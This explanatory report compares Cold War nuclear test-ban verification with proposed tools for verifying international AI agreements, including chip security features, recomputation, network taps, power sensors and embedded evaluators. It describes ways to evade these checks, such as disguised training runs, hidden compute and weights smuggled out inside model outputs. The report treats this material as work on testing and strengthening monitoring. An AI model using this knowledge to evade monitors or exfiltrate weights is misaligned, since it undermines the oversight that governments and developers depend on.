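The United States most likely chose the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in 1974 because it interfered least with American weapons development. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of these limits, so the choice did not depend on what seismologists could measure.

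Seismologists then had to convert Soviet magnitudes into yields without Soviet data. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange such data after ratifying it, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. But President Carter preferred to pursue a complete ban, and the Reagan administration worried that ratification would lead to further limits. By delaying ratification, the United States helped prolong the uncertainty it was complaining about, and the exchange took place only in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

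American officials had early evidence that the Nevada formula exaggerated yields elsewhere. When analysts applied it to Long Shot, the 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, report that studies within the Defense Department demonstrated the problem in the early 1970s, but the government refused to accept them. In 1977 it finally agreed to subtract 0.2 units from Soviet magnitudes, a figure that Evernden and Marsh say officials set "by bureaucratic fiat". Evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40 for the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45, and for large explosions in Nevada they used the formula

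log₁₀(Y) = 1.25m − 4.95

where Y is the yield in kilotons and m the magnitude. The table applies it to a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached in the years after 1976.

| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kt |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 6.00 | 355 kt |
| 0.40, the minimum that evidence supported in 1977 | 5.80 | 200 kt |
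| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh | 5.75 | 173 kt |

Two separate methods supported the larger correction. Surface waves lose little energy in the hot rock under Nevada, so analysts can use them to estimate yields without correcting for that loss. These estimates were a third to a quarter of those from uncorrected P-waves. P-wave travel times also implied a correction of about 0.45.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The evidence did not justify the accusation, but it did not rule out small violations either. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests came out at roughly 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh argued that the local rock or a slight error in the formula could explain the excess, and a correction of 0.50 would have put a magnitude 6.2 test at 150 kilotons. The treaty also allowed one or two slight,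 unintended breaches a year. Van der Vink and Paine found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit, given the normal scatter in the measurements.

From 1983, the administration promoted an on-site method that used a cable buried near the bomb to track the shock wave through the rock, which moves faster after a larger explosion. Its claimed accuracy was a factor of 1.3. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reports that the best seismic methods could achieve 1.5 to 1.6 from outside the country, and also 1.3 once specialists had calibrated the site. Even with the older factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion had only one chance in 40 of appearing to comply, and the chance that two would both appear to comply was one in 1,600. The cable method requires advance notice and equipment within metres of the explosion, so it would be useless for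 finding secret tests under a complete ban. Lamb worried that people would nevertheless come to see it as essential to any future agreement.

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to a joint experiment in which each country would set off a nuclear bomb at its own site and both would measure each explosion. The American explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988. Its expected yield was about 140 kilotons. According to press reports that Lamb cites, the US seismic network also indicated about 140, while two cable measurements gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160. If the yield was 140 and the cable method was as accurate in Nevada as officials claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300.

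The experiment could not establish which method was right, because the two sides had agreed in advance to treat one of the cable readings as the true yield. A single test is also weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. But the result weakened the argument that seismic estimates were clearly inferior.

The two governments then negotiated new verification rules. These included on-site inspections for planned tests above 35 kilotons and geological data on the test sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on September 25, 1990. Van der Vink and Paine, who were critics of US policy, believe the delay had more to do with disputes inside the US government over limiting tests than with verification. Later events support their view, since the Bush administration still wanted an indefinite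 trial period of the new rules before it would consider further limits.

### The Senate vote of 1999

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. On October 13, 1999, 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short.

The treaty's monitoring network still had no certified stations and was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. Opponents wanted confidence that it would also detect much smaller or muffled tests. Many also argued that the United States might need to test again to keep its own weapons reliable, and better monitoring could not resolve that objection.

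Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the ratification of three earlier treaties, had concluded that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political by the final vote. The Senate left little time for this in 1999, when it voted on the test ban treaty less than two weeks after scheduling the debate. More time might have reduced disagreement over whether tests could be detected, but probably not over whether to give up testing. The treaty's monitoring network has since surpassed its design goal, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

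### Politics and the standard of proof

Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* follows the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. A treaty needed a coalition within each government as well as a bargain between governments. Daley concludes that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, and political actors choose within that range. In the argument over decoupling, for example, opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheater, while supporters emphasised the practical difficulties. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) argued that treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence had become more of a hindrance than a help.

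Politics can also make a government too lenient. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government often avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. In the yield dispute, the government instead alleged violations on weak evidence. Which error is more likely probably depends on whether the people in power want the treaty to survive.

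A 2026 comparison from Uppsala University suggests that politics affects the design of verification as well as the debate about it. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent
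- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions for countries to use their own satellites and other remote sensors
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet strategic weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection system, scored only 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions to political conditions, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons and abilities to demand strict checks from each other.

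The scores should be read cautiously because they came out of a two-day research event and the researchers chose the weights themselves, giving the most to access and the number of mechanisms. The scores describe what an agreement provides for, not whether its members considered that adequate. A database of agreements also leaves out failed attempts, such as the complete ban sought in 1963. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

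Political conditions can also change quickly. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Why inspection can look like espionage

A government can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in, but they may also learn how to attack it or outcompete it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one country might secretly arm and another monitors it. The first will keep the agreement if

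δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. S is the value the agreement creates, G is the benefit of becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. In each period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not succeeded. The factor δ gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones.

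With invented values of 100 for S, 300 for G, 5 for k and 0.2 for λ, and no discounting, τ must be at least 0.44, or 0.69 if G rises to 400. A more tempting weapon therefore needs closer monitoring. Closer monitoring requires more access, which also gives the monitoring country a greater advantage if it later attacks or starts an arms race, so there is a limit to how much access the other country can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if the access needed is within that limit. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two countries could always reach an agreement in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

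Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces, partly because inspections would have shown how poorly prepared it was. The naval treaties of the period needed no inspections because battleships are hard to build in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq might have hidden weapons work in the palaces, but inspectors could also have learned about Saddam's personal security there.

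Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is such an obstacle only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. That fits 1963, when the Soviets rejected inspections as a cover for espionage, but it fits the later cases less well. By 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to let Americans measure an explosion at its main test site, but the US government still resisted a complete ban. In 1999 the treaty already provided for on-site inspections. Domestic opposition can evidently block an agreement even when the other side accepts intrusive checks.

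The problem's difficulty also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, identify two properties that matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

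| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can do much of the checking | Warships: countries rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: inspectors need close access, but it reveals little about other forces | Biotechnology: inspectors need close access, and it reveals too much |

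Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same group as biotechnology, where they found almost no successful agreements. They suggest governments may do better to regulate how others use such technologies than to limit who has them. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about compute, because a large training cluster is fairly visible. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence agencies.

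### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that these problems make one another worse in AI. Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. Monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how the chips were used. These could show compliance, but also how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears revealing this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, which requires more access and increases the original fear. More capable AI could speed up the cycle by extracting more information about both compliance and secrets from the same data.

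Coe and Vaynman's cases strongly support the first step. Daley adds that governments must consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from stored data.

Withholding data increases doubt only if the monitoring country can't get the information elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had made inspections unnecessary. Getting the information elsewhere looks harder for AI, since satellites can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing.

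Greater doubt has not consistently led to stricter standards. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved in the early 1960s. In the 1980s, however, officials demanded greater accuracy even though seismic estimates had improved. The amount of doubt seems to have mattered less than whether leaders wanted an agreement.

A higher standard does not always require more intrusion. Calibrating the Soviet test site could have made seismic estimates about as accurate as the cable method, without foreign specialists attending every large test.

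The cycle is therefore possible but not inevitable. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis reduces both the access a monitoring country needs and the access its rival can safely give, so whether it helps depends on which falls more. Suppose, on an invented scale, that one side needs 50 units of access and the other can tolerate 60. Lowering these figures to 40 and 35 would make an agreement impossible, while lowering them to 40 and 55 would leave more room for one than before. Daley doesn't estimate either effect, so the argument shows that progress in monitoring could backfire, but not that it probably will. It also assumes that both governments want some limits or warning, which a country confident of a lasting lead in AI might not.

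### Separating the evidence from the secret

Privacy-preserving methods could interrupt the cycle at the start by giving monitors the evidence they need and little else. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles, is a precedent. In early talks the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both governments came to consider the arrangement good enough.

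For AI, the equivalent would be a cryptographic proof that a training run had stayed within a limit, without disclosing the run's data or methods. Daley supports this approach and argues that the inspected country should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has reduced unwanted disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but this does not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile government. A rival could still work out when a laboratory ran its experiments by combining many individually harmless reports with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use.

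A neutral inspection body could also keep each government's secrets from the other, provided both trusted it. Iraq had reason to distrust the UN's inspection teams, since the CIA had infiltrated them.

Even with a perfect cryptographic proof, governments would still have to decide how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley proposes that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists start testing possible systems together before negotiating positions become fixed. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

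## The tools for checking AI development and what has been tested

Researchers have designed most of the tools that states would need to check each other's AI work, but have tested only some of them. Most published tests involve single chips, small groups of chips or small open models. Some results are very good, but none shows that a state could confidently verify what happens in a rival's large data centres.

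### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists. They divide the two basic tasks, checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones, into four. Inspectors would need to establish that:

- the owner's account of each declared use is true
- the declared use follows the rule
- known data centres did no other large-scale work
- there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips

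To rule out other work at a known site, inspectors would add up the time its chips spent on confirmed jobs and subtract it from the total available. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm the purpose of 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 could run 1,000 chips for 12.5 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends detecting hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for the buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a search for one huge building might miss the training because developers are getting better at spreading it across several sites. But inspectors would also have to trace the millions of chips that have already left the factories.

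### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible tools into six layers by similarity. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four tasks, so inspectors who lost confidence in one could still use the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What it depends on | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records, made by the chip, of the programs and data it used | Chips that neither their owner nor their maker can secretly alter | Features that would withstand a state, and a way to check a finished chip against its design |
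| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Taps on all the relevant cables, and data that inspectors' computers can decrypt | Suitable taps, and a proven way to match the traffic to declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Sealed sensors, and knowledge of what the declared work should look like | Purpose-built sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a reliable way to infer the amount of computation |
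| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Safe, regular contact between employees and inspectors | Agreed rules and channels, but no new technology |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Access to employees, and the difficulty of lying convincingly | An agreed list of permitted questions |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | The skill of each country's own agencies | Little new technology, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

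Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. As of early 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of those problems. Computer security specialists usually assume that a chip's designer, manufacturer or owner is trustworthy, but a government might be able to make all three help hide a violation.

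The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is hard to estimate and depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent with 300 people but only 18 percent with 20. The 1 percent figure is invented, and in reality colleagues influence each other, but the example shows how much protection could be lost if AI took over much of the staff's work.

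People can also strengthen the technical layers by revealing violations. Tampering with a chip's design, for example, would normally involve several of the chipmaker's employees, any of whom might reveal it. Intelligence agencies have long helped expose violations too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

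### Security features in chips

Some chips have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job the chip ran. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to each other.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a practical demonstration of confidential computing by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. With this method, a company could have its model tested without handing it over, and the testers could keep their questions secret. Keeping them secret would be useful in a weapons evaluation, because the questions may contain dangerous knowledge.

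Harack argues that companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a more cautious assessment from a workshop of over 100 researchers and engineers on May 17, 2026. According to this summary by the organisers, current versions are generally impractical for training or running the most powerful models at scale, because those models take up several terabytes of memory. Both accounts give reason to doubt that the protection would stop a determined state. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, and the workshop summary warns that it provides limited defence against sophisticated physical attacks.

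Past flaws in such features support these doubts. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would guard. A state would run its work on its own chips, which would produce a tamper-evident record, and later bring the data to the neutral site for checking. This proposal is still a design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes more generally that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

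### Recomputation

Inspectors could also check a declared job by repeating part of it on a computer they trust, which is called recomputation. They do not need to repeat everything. If they choose records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number of records checked. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The total number of records makes no difference.

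An AI model may not give the same answer twice, even to the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though its operators had turned off deliberate randomness. An inspector who gets a different answer therefore has to determine whether it came from harmless rounding or a false declaration.

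The DiFR method does this by reproducing the model's random choices. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each possible next token it calculates a score, and the software adds random noise so that the answers vary. It then picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

Here ℓ is the model's score for the token, g is the noise and T, called the temperature, sets how much the noise counts. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. An inspector who has the model, the text and the seed can recreate the noise exactly, so an honest provider's choices should differ only through rounding. The inspector measures the difference as

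δ = z(inspector's token) − z(provider's token)

Suppose the inspector's calculation gives "shore" a total of 4.4, "bank" 4.2 and "tiger" 1.4. If the provider's text has "shore", δ is zero. If it has "bank", δ is 0.2, which could easily be due to rounding, but "tiger" would give a much more suspicious δ of 3.0. The inspector averages the results over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

When Karvonen and colleagues tested this on open models, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. They also tested a model compressed to four bits per number, a common way to save money that slightly changes the answers. With 300 tokens from each model, the method ranked the compressed one as more suspicious than the honest one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from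 normal variation when the honest results came from two types of chip.

Checking can take less computing time than the original work, because a model can process a finished text all at once, often three to five times faster than it could write it. By contrast, zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, have been extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a fairly small model. The gap has since narrowed, and the workshop summary calls real-time proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

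Companies have their own reasons to want verifiable inference, proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company behind the Kimi K2 model compared outside providers running it with its own version, and some matched only 61 to 72 percent of the time on one measure. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. An inspector could use the same technology to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed an evaluation.

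Recomputation could also make it harder to smuggle stolen data out of a data centre inside a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on four open models. For one of them, the paper estimated that checking would limit hidden information to under 0.5 percent of the output. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

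These tests all concern inference. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning random segments of training in the same way, but they note that inspectors would need further safeguards against fabricated records. The workshop participants treated proof about training as a direction for future research. Rules on building new models would depend on verifying training, so this gap is serious.

### Network taps

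Recomputation checks only the records inspectors receive. To make sure the records are complete, inspectors could use network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap for every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. They could later ask the data centre's owner for the data behind some of them, and a secure facility would check it without showing it to the inspectors. The owner could watch everything the tap sent to the inspectors. The design uses simple optical parts to split light so that both sides can check the results without having to trust the same computer chip.

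As of June 2026 the device had been specified but not demonstrated. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a working demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months. They say the design's main limit is that taps at the boundary do not directly prevent secret work inside. The taps are meant to stop the results of that work from leaving unnoticed. The design also assumes that inspectors physically monitor the site to ensure that no other connection exists.

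Taps between individual chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a complete system of taps and recomputation for existing data centres, which is also only a design. Two countries would each repeat the work on computers they trusted and compare results.

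Two small companies have started practical work on verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification tools to find their weaknesses. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no results from either project. Lucid's arrangement is still valuable because developers are poor judges of their own tools' security.

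### Measuring power use

Sensors have the most published test results. Training software periodically stops to update the model, which creates a recognisable pattern in how much electricity a chip draws.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. From 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their software learned to tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds absent from its training data. The method also assumes that nobody can falsify the readings, but the chips lack the protections needed to ensure this.

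An outside sensor avoids that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested the software on each kind after leaving it out of the training data. Detection was at least 99 percent for three of them. For the fourth, it ranged from 48 to 88 percent, and rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule designed for that disguise. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of how well the software would detect a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

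*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 24, 2026) reports a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU during permitted work and had the software flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the reference recordings are faulty, the monitor could miss training without any sign of a problem. The test also used a model that is tiny by frontier AI standards.

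A tool that rarely raises false alarms on one chip could still overwhelm inspectors at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. However, one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. The energy a chip uses is roughly

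E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the energy each operation takes and E₀ is the energy for cooling and other overheads. A meter measures E, but r varies with the kind of calculation and the chip's settings. Seismologists had a similar problem when they converted magnitude into yield.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. Using measurements of NVIDIA A100 chips, they found a worst case of 1.16 times the chips' entire capacity for the declared type of calculation. This is a cautious upper limit because it combines the worst value of each uncertain quantity, and real chips might not reach all those values at once. Still, they conclude that power measurements alone "constrain compute weakly".

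Under the most favourable extra conditions they considered, the figure fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent of capacity. This is a large improvement, but at a site with 100,000 chips it would still leave room for the work of 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale, so the leftover capacity could be enough for a violation. Power meters would therefore need support from other tools even under these conditions.

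Tests of whole data centres are further behind. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect training from a facility's total power use, but its data come from a mathematical model rather than measurements at a real facility.

### When access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that increased access, such as physical inspection of data centres, "can often substitute" for technology that does not exist yet. Their clearest example is locating chips. A future chip might prove where it is by responding quickly to servers at known locations, but this would require better security than today's chips have. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

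Another example is limiting the cables between chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models efficiently but would be poorly suited to training a large new one together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the owner's code. This approach depends on how developers train models now, which could change.

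The most extreme form of access requires hardly any new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that until better tools are ready, countries would probably have to accept either continuous on-site monitoring or switching off AI chips. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, but its owner loses all the benefits of using it.

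Scher and Thiergart's argument is convincing for counting chips and checking cables. It is weaker for finding out what a chip is calculating, because an inspector standing next to the chip can't tell. They acknowledge that repeating declared work would require computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They also assume that governments strongly want an agreement. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not even agree on how many inspections to allow. Relying on access instead of technology would shift much of the difficulty from engineers to diplomats, who would have to persuade governments to let in inspectors who might learn their secrets.

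### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as their own employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that outsiders had mostly tested models before release through external interfaces. They learned little this way about how a company protected its models or used them internally.

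Anthropic was among the first to act. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

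The value of such evaluations depends largely on the terms of access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their pay not to depend on their findings. GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research warned that the evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

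These arrangements show that a company can let outsiders see sensitive work without making all of it public. Checking a rival state would be much harder. Anthropic chose to invite METR, and the evaluators do not work for a foreign government that would benefit from the company's secrets. They mainly assess whether the company is managing its risks, so they do not have to prove that it is running no hidden data centres. A government could also order many companies and officials to support the same deception. Like the mock inspection in Namibia, these arrangements are useful practice, but they do not test whether checks would work on an unwilling host.

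### Compared with seismology in 1958

In late 2026, AI verification has more test data than seismology had when the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban opened, but it is further than seismology was from observing the activity it is meant to verify.

| | Seismology in 1958 | AI verification in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | One contained nuclear explosion | About 3,000 recorded computing jobs in three studies of chip readings, all far smaller than frontier training |
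| Signal | Crosses borders without permission | Usually requires equipment inside the data centre |
| Leading method | Direction of first motion, which later failed because of noise | Recomputation and recognising power patterns, both accurate in small tests |
| Deliberate evasion | Not discussed by the experts | Included in all three studies of chip readings |
| Records | Mostly on paper and rarely seen by outsiders | Often digital and public |
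| Complete system | A design for about 170 land stations, never built | Designs for whole data centres, and pilots on racks of chips |
| Expected performance | 90 percent of events of 5 kilotons or more | No agreed figure |

AI researchers' main advantage over seismologists is that they can create their own test cases. Seismologists had to wait for governments to explode nuclear bombs, whereas Rahman and Tajdari could stage hundreds of forbidden training runs in about 117 hours of chip time. They could also repeatedly attack their own method and improve it.

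But a method that works in a small test may not work elsewhere. The first-motion method failed because of noise, and noise could also disrupt a power sensor that works on one chip running one job when it is used in a building where thousands of chips run many jobs at once. Seismologists gained confidence in the surface-wave method partly because it also worked in a new place, the Aleutian Islands. Rahman and Tajdari ran a similar test by training their software on one type of chip and testing it on another. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent between types of data-centre chip, but often fell below 50 percent when the software had been trained on consumer chips. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single H200 hosted by Amodo, so their results do not yet show whether the outside sensor works as well on other hardware.

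Negotiators in 1958 also had an estimate of the smallest explosion the proposed network could identify. The estimate was unreliable, but it gave governments a specific claim to argue about and test. The closest equivalent for AI is the calculation by Kimpson and colleagues of how much computation a power meter might miss. It covers only one of the six layers, and no comparable figure exists for a system that combines them.

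## How AI progress can outdate the tools that check it

A one-kiloton explosion in East Kazakhstan produces the same seismic signal today as it would have in 1960, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Developers also find new sources of capability that existing rules don't cover, and AI has begun to expose flaws in the mathematics that some verification equipment may depend on.

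### A fixed limit on a falling requirement

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and better methods make training three times as efficient each year. Both figures are only an illustration. After t years, the computation needed for the same capability is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. After three years, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A developer could then reach it with less than 4 percent of the permitted computation. Using the full allowance, the developer could build a model that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10^27 operations.

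A recent estimate of the real rate is lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or roughly 1.9 times a year.

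| Years after the limit takes effect | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain | Operations needed, 1.9-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |

The lower rate is also uncertain. Patel and Han's figures come from training runs of 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the limit in the example, and cover only public methods and data. Gains at the largest scale could be bigger or smaller. But even at 1.9-fold a year, the same capability needs only about 15 percent of the original computation after three years.

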